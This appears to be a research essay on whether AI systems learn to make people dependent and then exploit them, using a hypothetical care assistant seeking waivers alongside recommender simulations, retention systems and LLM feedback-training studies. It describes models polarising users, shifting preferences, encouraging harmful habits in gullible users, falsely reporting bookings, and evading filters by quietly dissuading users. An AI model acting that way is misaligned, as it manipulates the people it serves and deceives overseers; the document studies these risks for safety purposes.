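A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it acts differently from how it would have acted after the same training in a world where its actions could not affect users' later interests. In the paper that defines this term, a small simulation with political posts produced a recommender that does this. To test the care assistant, one could train one copy in a simulated town where its actions can affect residents' dependence, and another in a version where dependence follows a fixed course whatever the assistant does. If only the first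 copy takes over errands and holds back its requests for waivers, it exploits user tampering.

This test is too broad, however. A recommender that avoids clickbait because clickbait would sour its users acts differently from one trained where nothing could sour them, so it strictly meets the definition of exploiting tampering, although its users are better off. The same is true of an assistant that teaches residents to book their own visits because dependence would harm them. The test for cultivation avoids this problem by removing only the reward that dependence brings. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes a comparison of this kind. The agent can take the same action in both versions of a task, but the action helps it reach its goal in only one. In the care town, the assistant could take over errands in both versions, but this would affect signatures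 in only one.

### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

Reward tampering is a better-studied problem, in which a system changes the process that determines its own reward. In the standard model, the reward depends partly on hidden parameters that have a fixed, intended value. The system earns reward according to its current estimate of those parameters, and it can act to shift that estimate. For example, if an assistant learned from a survey how much residents value quick visits, interfering with the survey would be reward tampering in this sense.

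Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering works differently. A click is worth the same before and after the user's interests change, so the reward function is intact. The tampering changes the environment, because the user now responds differently to the next recommendation. They call this "transition tampering", after the transition function that gives the probability of each next state.

The distinction matters because three of the four remedies they consider for reward tampering require that the hidden parameters not affect the next state. A recommender can't meet that condition, because users' interests affect their clicks and it needs information about clicks to learn anything.

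Waivers fit this account well. The assistant's formula for total wellbeing stays the same when a resident signs. Her dependence affects how likely she is to sign, and her signature affects what the assistant may do, but both are changes in the town, not in the formula. A designer could therefore protect the formula against all interference without weakening the assistant's incentive to cultivate her dependence. The condition on hidden parameters also fails, because the plan works only if dependence affects what the resident does next.

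The remaining remedy, which Everitt and colleagues proposed for recommenders, is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this could work in principle, but doubt that anyone yet knows how to build a detailed enough model or how to tell changes caused by the recommender from natural ones. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a model of her old interests would keep political posts from her. Predicting whether a resident would have signed a waiver before she relied on the assistant has the same weakness. She might have refused last year but have a good reason to agree now, such as a new diagnosis that her pharmacist should know about.

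### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add rewards and time in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process extends the ordinary kind with a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change both the world and θ, and the same event can earn a different reward under a different θ. An objective therefore has to specify which θ is used to score events. Recommenders that maximise total clicks implicitly score each step using the person's θ at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward.

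Whether an AI influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probability distribution of θ over time from what it would be under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person.

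The paper's main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. An AI system that shows him one earns a reward of −100 and turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each further one earns +100. If the system stops, he returns to his old self. Showing him one at every step gives a total reward of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Assuming that doing nothing earns 0, the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to keep showing them, although the original Bob wanted none.

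Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of the person opposes. Carroll and colleagues give numbers that would have this effect in the care town. An independent resident scores a month at 5 if the assistant leaves her errands alone and 0 if it takes them over, while a dependent resident scores the same months at 25 and 20. Both would rather do their own errands. But a resident becomes and stays dependent only if the assistant takes over her errands, and a run of 20s gives more total reward than a run of 5s. The assistant therefore takes over the errands every month except the last.

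This kind of influence incentive is broader than a control incentive. Carroll and colleagues say that a system rewarded only for acting at random has an influence incentive if its actions happen to change people, while Everitt and colleagues would call that change a side effect. An assistant whose good care made people trust it more would also have an influence incentive, even if the trust never brought it any reward, so finding such an incentive does not establish cultivation.

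The definition is also too narrow for this case. The trust and preference channels change what a resident believes or wants, which θ covers, but the leverage channel can work without changing either. If the nurse's line has closed, a resident with the same beliefs and values as last year may sign because she has nowhere else to turn, and the definition would not count this as influence.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object to using inaction as a benchmark. One objective that Carroll and colleagues propose allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend it in practice. Carroll and colleagues concede that it may be too cautious. Kanwal and Tran regard influence as unavoidable and would limit what kinds of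 change an AI may cause. One of their limits is that the person should not end up rejecting how things went. If a resident had come to care less about privacy, the AI would easily meet this limit, which is presumably why they also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs.

### A theorem about long horizons

Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues generalises Bob's case to a class of simple models. The person has two cognitive states, original and influenced, and starts in the original one. The model is finite and deterministic, so each action has one certain outcome. The AI can reach a situation where some action moves the person to the influenced state, and nothing moves her back. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy that never makes the change. Then, whenever the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises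 real-time reward influences the person.

The proof works because reaching the influencing action takes a fixed number of steps, which can lose only a limited amount of reward. After that, the influenced person yields an average of ε more reward per step. This gain grows roughly as ε times the length of the horizon, so over a long enough horizon it exceeds the initial loss.

The theorem does not cover Bob's case because he recovers when the system stops. A long horizon still makes it optimal to influence him, so influence does not have to be irreversible to be optimal.

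### Longer and shorter horizons can each make things worse

Keeping horizons short, as the theorem might suggest, removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. A system that plans for fewer steps than a form of influence takes cannot carry it out on purpose, and one that plans for slightly more may still gain too little reward to make it worthwhile. But some influence brings reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes the user think less of later recommendations, so a system chooses it when it looks only one step ahead, but not when it looks further. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues construct further cases in which influence is worthwhile only at horizons of middling length, or alternates between being worthwhile and not as the horizon grows.

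| Case | Reward with influence | Reward without it | Horizons at which influence is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | −100, then 100 at every step | 0 at every step | 3 steps or more |
| Clickbait | Higher now, lower later | Steady | 1 step |
| Gain that wears off | −10, −10, then 9, 8, 7 and so on | 1 at every step | 6 to 15 steps |
| Alternating | 1 at every step | Nearly 0, then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on | Odd numbers of steps |

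The alternating case is contrived, but dependence could plausibly resemble the gain that wears off. Suppose a dependent resident signs useful waivers and then slowly loses her health and her friends. An assistant whose reward counts those losses would leave her independent if it planned for 20 steps, but would make her dependent if it planned for ten. If the reward omits the losses, they won't discourage the assistant at any planning horizon.

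Changing the horizon can also replace one problem with another. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender whose designers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait, which enables it to learn to make users addicted. Similarly, the town's assistant might learn to flatter residents if it is scored on each call, but scoring it on a year of calls instead would give it an incentive to make them dependent.

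A system may in effect plan further ahead than it appears to. For example, a recommender may choose one video at a time while its designers score each choice by how long the user keeps watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the designers keep retraining it on the results, it should approach the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose. Likewise, an assistant that handles each call separately would in effect have a long horizon if its designers scored every call by whether the resident signed a waiver within the year.

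An assistant that always plans a fixed time ahead can behave differently from one with a deadline. Suppose each month of building goodwill earns a reward of 1, and asking for a waiver earns 5 but ends the relationship. An assistant with a fixed end date builds goodwill until the last month and then asks. One that always plans two months ahead prefers building goodwill now and asking next month, for a total of 6, to asking now for 5. It faces the same choice next month, so it keeps building goodwill and never asks. Carroll and colleagues give a two-state example of this pattern. The pattern would make cultivation hard to recognise, because an observer could wait years for the request.

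### Does the theorem cover dependence and waivers?

The proof requires a lasting condition that the AI can bring about and that raises the average reward, but the condition need not be a change in the person's mind. It could be a closed nurse's line or a permanent waiver. The proof therefore still works for the leverage channel, even though that channel falls outside the definition of influence.

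The requirement of a lasting gain is more restrictive. A waiver that brings a single gain of 100 adds 10 a month over ten months but only 0.1 a month over a thousand, so its long-run average is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The AI may still benefit from building dependence, as in the two-period model, but one has to calculate this for each case.

A standing waiver that brings 10 a month does meet the condition. Suppose a resident would never sign while independent but would certainly sign after a year of cultivation, which reduces the assistant's payoff by 5 a month. The assistant has lost 60 by the time she signs and needs six months to recover it, so cultivation is the best policy for any horizon longer than 18 months. With discounting and no end date, it is best if the monthly discount factor is above about 0.91. If dependence harms the resident by more than 10 a month, and the assistant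 counts that harm, cultivation is not the best policy over any horizon.

The theorem also compares the plan with the best policy that never makes the person dependent. If an honest explanation would persuade the resident to sign, both routes end with 10 a month, so their long-run averages are equal. These averages don't include the time and effort each route takes, so the theorem does not determine which one the assistant would choose. Its conclusion applies only to people whose waiver the assistant could get in no other way, who are also the people with the strongest objections to signing.

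Determinism fails here, since nobody can be certain how a resident will respond. How much this matters depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If each monthly request has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the assistant has about a 90 percent chance of getting a signature within 22 months without making anyone dependent. Over a long enough horizon, asking repeatedly does as well as making residents dependent first. But if 10 percent of residents would sign at any time and the rest would sign only if they became dependent, repeating the request gains nothing. In that case, if 70 percent sign once dependent, making residents dependent first averages 7 a month per resident, compared with 1 for asking straight away.

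A model with chance also includes failures that a deterministic model leaves out. Suppose the 30 percent who refuse even when dependent are alarmed enough to leave the service, and each departure lowers total wellbeing by 25 a month. The average from cultivation then drops from 7 to −0.5, and asking straight away is better at every horizon.

### Can people recover?

Newer formal work bears most directly on the assumption of irreversibility. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who sometimes does what an AI adviser's message directs and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance is the chance that she follows the message. Engaging, flattering or dependence-building messages raise her reliance, though by less as it nears its maximum, and it fades when they stop. In the paper's example, a driver stops checking an assistant's directions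 because they are usually right. A year later, the driver has the same goals but cannot work out the route alone.

This model gives a rough estimate of how long cultivation takes in the care town. If a resident who decides for herself signs with probability 0.1, and one who follows the assistant's message always signs, then reliance has to reach two thirds for the overall chance of signing to be 0.7. If each month reliance gains 20 percent of the remaining distance to full reliance and loses 5 percent of its current level, it rises from zero to above two thirds in the seventh month. After cultivation stops, reliance takes a little over a year to fall by half.

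So in this model dependence is reversible, but the waiver may not be. If the waiver is permanent, the assistant has to keep the resident reliant only until she signs, because her later recovery doesn't undo it. If she can withdraw her consent, the assistant has to keep her reliant after she signs, much as the system in Bob's case has to keep showing him conspiracy theories. A permanent waiver can therefore provide the irreversibility that the theorem requires.

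For some people, dependence may be permanent. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models reliance and skill together. In the model, people delegate more when the AI performs better, and their skill changes with how much they delegate. Small differences in starting skill or reliance can lead to different long-run outcomes. The paper also proves that AI assistance can improve a person's performance at first but leave it worse in the long run than if they had never had the AI. This can happen without the AI aiming to make anyone dependent. The model suggests that two residents who look alike in their first month may differ in whether they could ever go back to managing without the AI.

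*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* calls its own equation a caricature. The equation leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks another route. Similarly, a resident might notice that the assistant has become very attentive and wonder what it is about to ask for.

Carroll and colleagues likewise treat the person as part of the environment, with no strategy of her own. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates users who react to recommendations. Under a fixed recommendation policy, users who kept clicking as before drifted furthest from their original opinions, while those who steadily clicked less returned to them. The platform earned most when users kept clicking and least when they cut back, which was the response that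 protected them.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead users must look to steer such a system. Suppose a user watches tempting videos for ten minutes at a time and useful ones for four. A recommender that maximises viewing time will favour the useful ones only if she opens the tempting ones less than 40 percent of the time. By declining them, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users who look ahead beyond a critical horizon can align the algorithm with their interests, while other users end up aligned with the algorithm's objective. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can shorten the critical horizon considerably.

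In the model, a user's interests stay fixed during a session, so it does not cover people whose wants the system is changing. It does show that the person's planning horizon matters as well as the AI's. In the care town, a resident could refuse every waiver so that the assistant learns not to ask. Refusing would be slightly inconvenient in the first month, but it could be far worse for her once she depends on the assistant for her medicine. It is therefore easiest for her to steer the assistant early, before she has any reason to think she needs to.

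## Have recommender systems learned to change users first and collect later?

Training may never find a strategy, even one that would earn more reward. Recommender systems are a good place to look for cases where it has, because they interact with the same person many times and are rewarded for how that person responds. None of the recommenders below has to ask for a waiver, so the evidence covers only part of the question, which is whether training can discover that changing people first earns more reward later.

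### A recommender that polarised its users

The closest published analogue is the simulation that Kasirzadeh and Evans built to test their idea of user tampering. In each episode, a recommender shows one simulated user 30 political posts in a row. It picks each post from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source and earns a reward of 1 for every click. It keeps count of the posts it has shown from each source and the clicks they received, but it has no direct information about the user's opinions. The five users start with these chances of clicking:

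| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender can change people through a single rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, they become more likely to click on left-wing posts, up to a probability of 0.75, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. The rule does not apply to the centrist. It draws on a 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views can make social media users more polarised.

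Under this rule, a recommender can get more clicks by tampering. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by a tenth of its current value. A recommender that shows this user only left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average (30 × 0.4). One that starts with seven right-wing posts gets only 0.7 clicks from them, but they raise that chance to the cap. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

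Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action in each state. They then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each user. With the two left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of an episode on centrist and left-wing posts, which helped to identify the user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not included in training.

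Immediate reward cannot explain the right-wing posts in the second quarter, because they lose clicks when they are shown. By contrast, the recommender could not polarise the centrist user, and simply showed posts that user already liked. Together, these results are good evidence that training selected the opposing posts for their later effect. The equivalent in the care town would be an assistant that gets to know a resident, gives up some immediate reward to make her dependent, and then asks for her waiver.

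However, Kasirzadeh and Evans built the opportunity for tampering into their simulation. They wrote the polarisation rule, nothing else affects users' opinions, and users never leave. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning over the deep-learning version that companies use, because the simple form provably approaches the best policy. The result therefore shows that the best policy in this simulation involved tampering and that a reliable learner found it, though an industrial system might not.

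They also compared the learned policy with a simpler one that picks posts at random for the first third of an episode, then sticks to the source with the best click rate. The simpler policy earned a similar reward, so they conclude that training produced a tampering policy even though safer ones did about as well. The comparison is slightly flawed because the simpler policy's ten random posts include about three from the opposing source, so it also polarises users a little by accident.

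The master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) built on an early version of this work, using a deep-learning agent and more elaborate simulated users. The users' opinions moved towards posts close to their own views and away from distant ones, and moved further the more they had clicked before. Users who saw too little that they liked could leave. When every click earned a reward, the agent shifted opinions only slightly. When only clicks on far-left or far-right posts earned one, it first showed moderate users mild posts, which built up their engagement, and then switched to extreme posts. Most of the users who stayed ended up near one of the two extremes, although about half of the centrists left.

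Sparr's two agents differ in the way the two-period model would predict. People click on posts they like from the first day, so an agent rewarded for any click gains little by changing them. Few moderates click on extreme posts, so an agent that needs those clicks has to change people first. A waiver that most residents would initially refuse is more like a click on an extreme post. However, Sparr designed the second agent's reward to encourage manipulation, and overall, users clicked on 59 percent of that agent's posts, compared with 60 percent of the other's.

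### What a longer horizon did to preferences

Before Carroll led the work on the long-horizon theorem, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared long and short planning horizons directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's preferences and each item of content as directions on a circle. The closer the two directions, the more engaging the item. Simulated users drifted towards preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. Those whose preferences lay in two regions of the circle also chose less randomly, which made them easier to please.

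Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to count only the immediate reward (a discount factor of 0) and another to count future rewards as well (a discount factor of 0.99). They scored the content users chose by the users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the feed had been random. They also trained versions whose reward included all three scores.

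| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences with a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its users gained nothing from what they chose, judged by their original preferences. It had moved them to a part of the circle where they were easy to satisfy. The short-horizon recommender moved its users in the same direction, but not as far. Adding the other two scores to the long-horizon system's reward removed most of the problem and reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

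A company cannot observe its users' preferences directly, as researchers can in a simulation, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated viewing histories. The model's estimates ranked the recommenders in the right order but understated the damage. The unpenalised long-horizon system had an estimated score of 1.28 on users' original preferences, but its true score was −0.08. An estimate of what a resident would have wanted before she relied on the assistant could also understate the damage.

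This experiment supports a weaker claim than the polarisation study. It shows that a longer horizon led to larger changes in people, but not that the recommender gave up reward at first to collect more later. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that.

### Short-sighted learners can find long-term plans

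Scoring an assistant on one call at a time may not be enough to make it safe. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already found a way for this approach to fail. In their simplest test, a learner chooses at every step whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating reduces its reward by 0.5 now and increases it by 1 at the next step. A learner that counts only immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners of this kind almost never did.

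They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner still counted only immediate reward. A learner that had cooperated on the previous step was receiving the benefit when the learners were compared, so it was more likely to be copied. Some short-sighted learners showed the same unwanted cooperation even without a population. In three runs out of five, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time, because it tended to repeat its last action and so attributed the reward from its previous cooperation to its current one.

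Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that tries to predict which article each user will click. Showing an article made the user more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training improved the predictions sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation guarantees some change in users, but the different training method increased it even though the measure of success stayed the same.

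The same could happen with the care assistant. Suppose its developers train it call by call, run ten versions in different towns, and each quarter keep the ones whose towns have the highest total wellbeing. A version that happens to make residents dependent will collect more waivers and raise its town's total. The developers will keep it, even though no version plans beyond the end of a call.

### Systems that companies train to bring people back

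Since those simulations, companies have trained working recommenders on whether people return. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes one at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. It learns to shorten the time between a user's visits. Its discount factor is 0.95 per visit, so a gap 14 visits ahead counts about half as much as the next one.

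Other teams rewarded different signs of a lasting relationship. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) describes a video recommender that also gets a higher reward when users return sooner. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a second Kuaishou system, which learns from the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) covers a model at Pinterest, an app for collecting images, that predicts whether users will come back to images they have saved. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader set of long-term rewards that Pinterest now uses in its home feed, search and notifications.

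| System | Live test | Gain over the system it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Kuaishou, over 100 days | 0.45% more app openings, 0.053% higher next-day retention |
| *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* | A large video platform | 0.015% higher next-day retention, 0.069% among less active users |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* | Kuaishou, 20% of users for two months | 0.021% higher weekly retention |
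| *Save, Revisit, Retain* | Pinterest, about 12 million users per group for two months | 0.95% to 1.42% more clicks on saved images |
| Wang and colleagues | Pinterest, 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks | 0.36% more sessions with a meaningful action, 0.1% more weekly users (reward for deeper sessions) |

These gains are small, but companies had already tuned these systems for engagement, and Cai and colleagues note that even a 0.01 percent rise in retention is statistically significant at this scale. The gains show that training on delayed signals can increase reliance. But people also return to a service because it has got better, and we can't tell from the reported measures whether leaving became harder, so the gains don't show cultivation.

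Pinterest's system comes closest to changing people in order to keep them as users. Wang and colleagues looked at users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team searched for behaviour on the day between the two periods that predicted this change, such as saving images or following a chain of related ones, and used the best predictors to design the system's rewards.

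One of the rewards is for getting users to engage with something outside their established interests. Wang and colleagues added it because they had observed that retention depends partly on people finding new uses for the app. In a live test, the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18 percent. Rewarding new interests in this way nearly fits the definition of user tampering, except that engineers found the link between new interests and later visits, and the system was only trained to exploit it. Users may also welcome the new interests. The test measured what people engaged with while the new feed was running, so it cannot establish that their interests changed permanently.

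Pinterest's testing also resembles the selection step in population-based training, because engineers choose which versions to keep. The team penalised images that users opened and abandoned within a second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed less active users drifting away. The team then set a different time threshold for those users, and in a month-long test activity held up for both groups. The ranking model predicts only what users will do in the near term, but the engineers judge each version by whether people keep coming back.

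### Have real recommendations changed what people want?

Evidence on preferences is harder to get than evidence on visits. A platform could give random groups of users different feeds and survey them afterwards, but *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) notes that platforms rarely publish their experiments. Outside researchers have mostly audited what a system recommends. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) lists audits of YouTube with conflicting results. One found that recommendations narrowed what users saw, especially for right-leaning users. Another covered 800 political channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral ones.

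*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) separated the system's influence from the viewer's own choices. One bot followed a real user's viewing path while a second followed only the recommendations. The second bot's videos were more moderate than those the user had chosen, and the difference was largest for the most partisan users.

This is evidence against the idea that YouTube was leading partisans to ever more extreme videos, but it is weaker evidence against tampering of the kind in the polarisation study. In that simulation, the recommender polarised right-wing users by showing them left-wing posts, and an audit of the average slant of its recommendations would have recorded this phase as moderation. The YouTube audit also used bots, which have no opinions to change, so it did not measure what the videos did to viewers.

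Boredom may limit how much a recommender gains by narrowing people's interests. *CIRS* (2022) examined a week of records from 7,176 users of a video platform and found that satisfaction with an item fell as the system recommended more items like it. The data are observational, but they suggest one reason why Pinterest's engineers found it worthwhile to broaden users' interests. Boredom would limit a care assistant less, since residents are unlikely to tire of having their medicine delivered on time.

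The field evidence therefore supports the claim that companies can train systems to increase reliance, but it does not show that a deployed recommender has learned to change its users' preferences to get more reward later.

### Would training miss the plan?

One could reasonably argue that the care assistant would never learn its plan in training, even if the plan would increase its reward. The waiver might come eight months after the first favours, so the assistant would have to try a long sequence of unusual actions before seeing any benefit. Each resident signs only once, and people sign or refuse for many reasons unrelated to the assistant.

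Delay is the most serious of these obstacles. Kuaishou's signal arrives within hours or days, and Cai and colleagues still found that the wait made training unstable. With their discount factor of 0.95, a waiver 240 daily visits away would count for less than one hundred-thousandth of its value. Even looking a shorter way ahead added little in their simulator, built from public data. Counting later visits as well as the next one reduced the average gap between visits from 2.00 to 1.96 days, while their full set of techniques for handling noise and delay reduced it to 1.89.

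When a result takes a long time to appear, engineers reward early signs of it. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to long-term engagement, whose signals are "sparse, delayed, and stochastic". A person or a program compares pairs of user histories and picks the one in which the user becomes more active. A model learns from these comparisons to give each recommendation a reward. The recommender can then learn to increase reliance without waiting to see whether the increase lasts.

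The town's designers might do something similar. Suppose they notice that residents who book more services through the assistant later add more to the town's wellbeing, so they reward the assistant for bookings. If part of that later gain comes from waivers, the assistant earns reward on every call for building dependence. It doesn't have to learn that a call in January can lead to a signed waiver in August, because the designers have already built that link into the reward, perhaps without thinking of waivers at all.

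The plan is easier to discover if its first steps increase total clicks on their own. A recommender that picks among three sources at random will start with seven opposing posts only about once in 2,200 episodes. But in the worked example above, even one opposing post at the start increases total clicks. It loses 0.3 clicks and adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on each of the next 29 posts, a gain of about 1.2. Training can therefore reach the full plan one post at a time.

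Training might not discover so easily that dependence leads to waivers. If every resident needed a full year of help before she would consider signing, a month of extra errands would produce no waivers, and training would have nothing to reinforce. But if residents differ, a little more dependence will persuade the few who were already close to agreeing, and training can build on that. Companies also limit how far their systems depart from past behaviour. Cai and colleagues give less weight to actions that the earlier policy would seldom have taken, which would slow the discovery of an unusual plan, but they also reward the system for reaching unfamiliar situations.

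A system can learn from one resident and apply the lesson to the next, so it matters less than it seems that each resident signs only once. The polarising recommender interacted with each user for only 30 posts, yet its policy worked on users it had never encountered. Krueger and colleagues deliberately moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit later from its own earlier actions. This hid the long-term incentive in nearly all the simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender.

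Noise hides only small effects. Suppose the town tries two versions of the assistant on 5,000 residents each, and 10 percent would normally sign. Chance alone will seldom produce a gap of more than 1.2 percentage points between the groups. If dependence raised the share who sign from 10 to 70 percent, as in the two-period model, the difference would be obvious, but an effect of half a point would probably go undetected. Finding out which of several hundred calls led a particular resident to sign would be far harder than comparing two versions.

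A system that has not learned such a plan might still learn it after an upgrade. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did only when the recommender predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly. With weaker recommenders, it changed users less. All of the recommenders were single-layer neural networks, so even the strong ones were far more limited learners than the language models a care assistant would use today.

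## Have language models exploited or created dependence when it paid?

Language models are the most likely systems to run something like the care assistant today. Such a model could exploit a resident who already depends on it, or make her dependent in order to exploit her later. Researchers have trained models that exploit simulated users who already depend on them. The evidence on whether models create dependence to exploit it later comes mostly from simulated businesses, in which the dependent party was another AI.

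The origin of the behaviour matters too. It is trained if rewards in the experiment selected it, prompted if someone asked for it, and spontaneous if the model chose it as a means to some other goal. Trained or spontaneous behaviour is better evidence that an AI could arrive at the plan unasked, because prompted behaviour shows only what a model can do on request.

### Models that learned to pick out dependent users

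Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. Other language models played these users and gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, training made approved kinds of reply more likely and disapproved kinds less likely, and the updated model started the next round. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings they tested.

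| Setting | Turns | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | 2 | Good news about a booking that had in fact failed | To report a false success, or put the user off booking |
| Advice | 2 | A good experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | 1 | Agreement with the user's views | To agree even with extreme views |

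At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy, so they divided the therapy users into two groups. The "gameable" users had backgrounds implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged their harmful habits. The others made their own decisions and preferred sound advice. Even when 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. It also did this when the backgrounds did not call anyone gullible, which suggests that it could use other cues.

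A calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose independent users approve of sound advice 80 percent of the time and of encouragement 20 percent, while dependent users approve of sound advice 40 percent of the time and of encouragement 90 percent. If 2 percent of users are dependent, giving everyone sound advice gets approval in 79.2 percent of conversations. Encouraging everyone gets 21.4 percent, and encouraging only the dependent users gets 80.2 percent. The model therefore scores highest by treating the two groups differently, and a developer watching the average would see approval rise by only one percentage point.

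With these numbers, when a user becomes dependent, her approval rate falls from 80 to 40 percent if the model gives everyone sound advice, but rises from 80 to 90 percent if it has learned to encourage dependent users. A system that had learned to exploit dependence would therefore gain approval by creating more of it, if its training covered a long enough period.

The therapy experiment could not have shown a model making people dependent, because each conversation consisted of one reply and the written background fixed the user's dependence before it began. It does show that training can select for exploiting people who are already vulnerable. It doesn't separate dependence from gullibility, since one description covered both. The users had nothing to lose by disapproving, so the model exploited something closer to trust than to leverage over them.

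The advice setting comes slightly closer to changing people first and benefiting later. A user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asks the model what to do. She then acts, and the outcome affects her ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned to play down the risks, which made her more likely to go ahead and rate the model well afterwards. But Williams and colleagues call the setting unrealistic, and they wrote the good experience into the simulation, much as the designers of the polarising recommender wrote in its polarisation rule.

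They also tried training over as many as ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not significantly more common than with one or two. They attributed this to a weak training method, so the result is weak evidence of what a better method would produce.

The care assistant might not need to plan ahead. Suppose its good service makes residents dependent, and training scores each request for a waiver by whether the resident signs. Training could then teach it to press the residents who seem most dependent, even though it never looks beyond the current conversation. This would not count as cultivation, because the assistant did not serve residents well in order to make them dependent. But residents would still become dependent before it asked them for a waiver, and a shorter planning horizon would not prevent that.

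### Why the behaviour was hard to remove or notice

Williams and colleagues first tried to remove the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data.

They then had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one that gave GPT-4o-mini written principles and one that used the discarded conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from reporting false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to recognise as manipulation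 than a false report, and a user who gives up the trip never discovers that the booking system was broken.

A filter on the care assistant could fail in the same way. It would probably catch a threat to stop a resident's medicine deliveries unless she signed the form, but it might miss a friendly reminder, sent just before the form, of everything the assistant had done for her that month.

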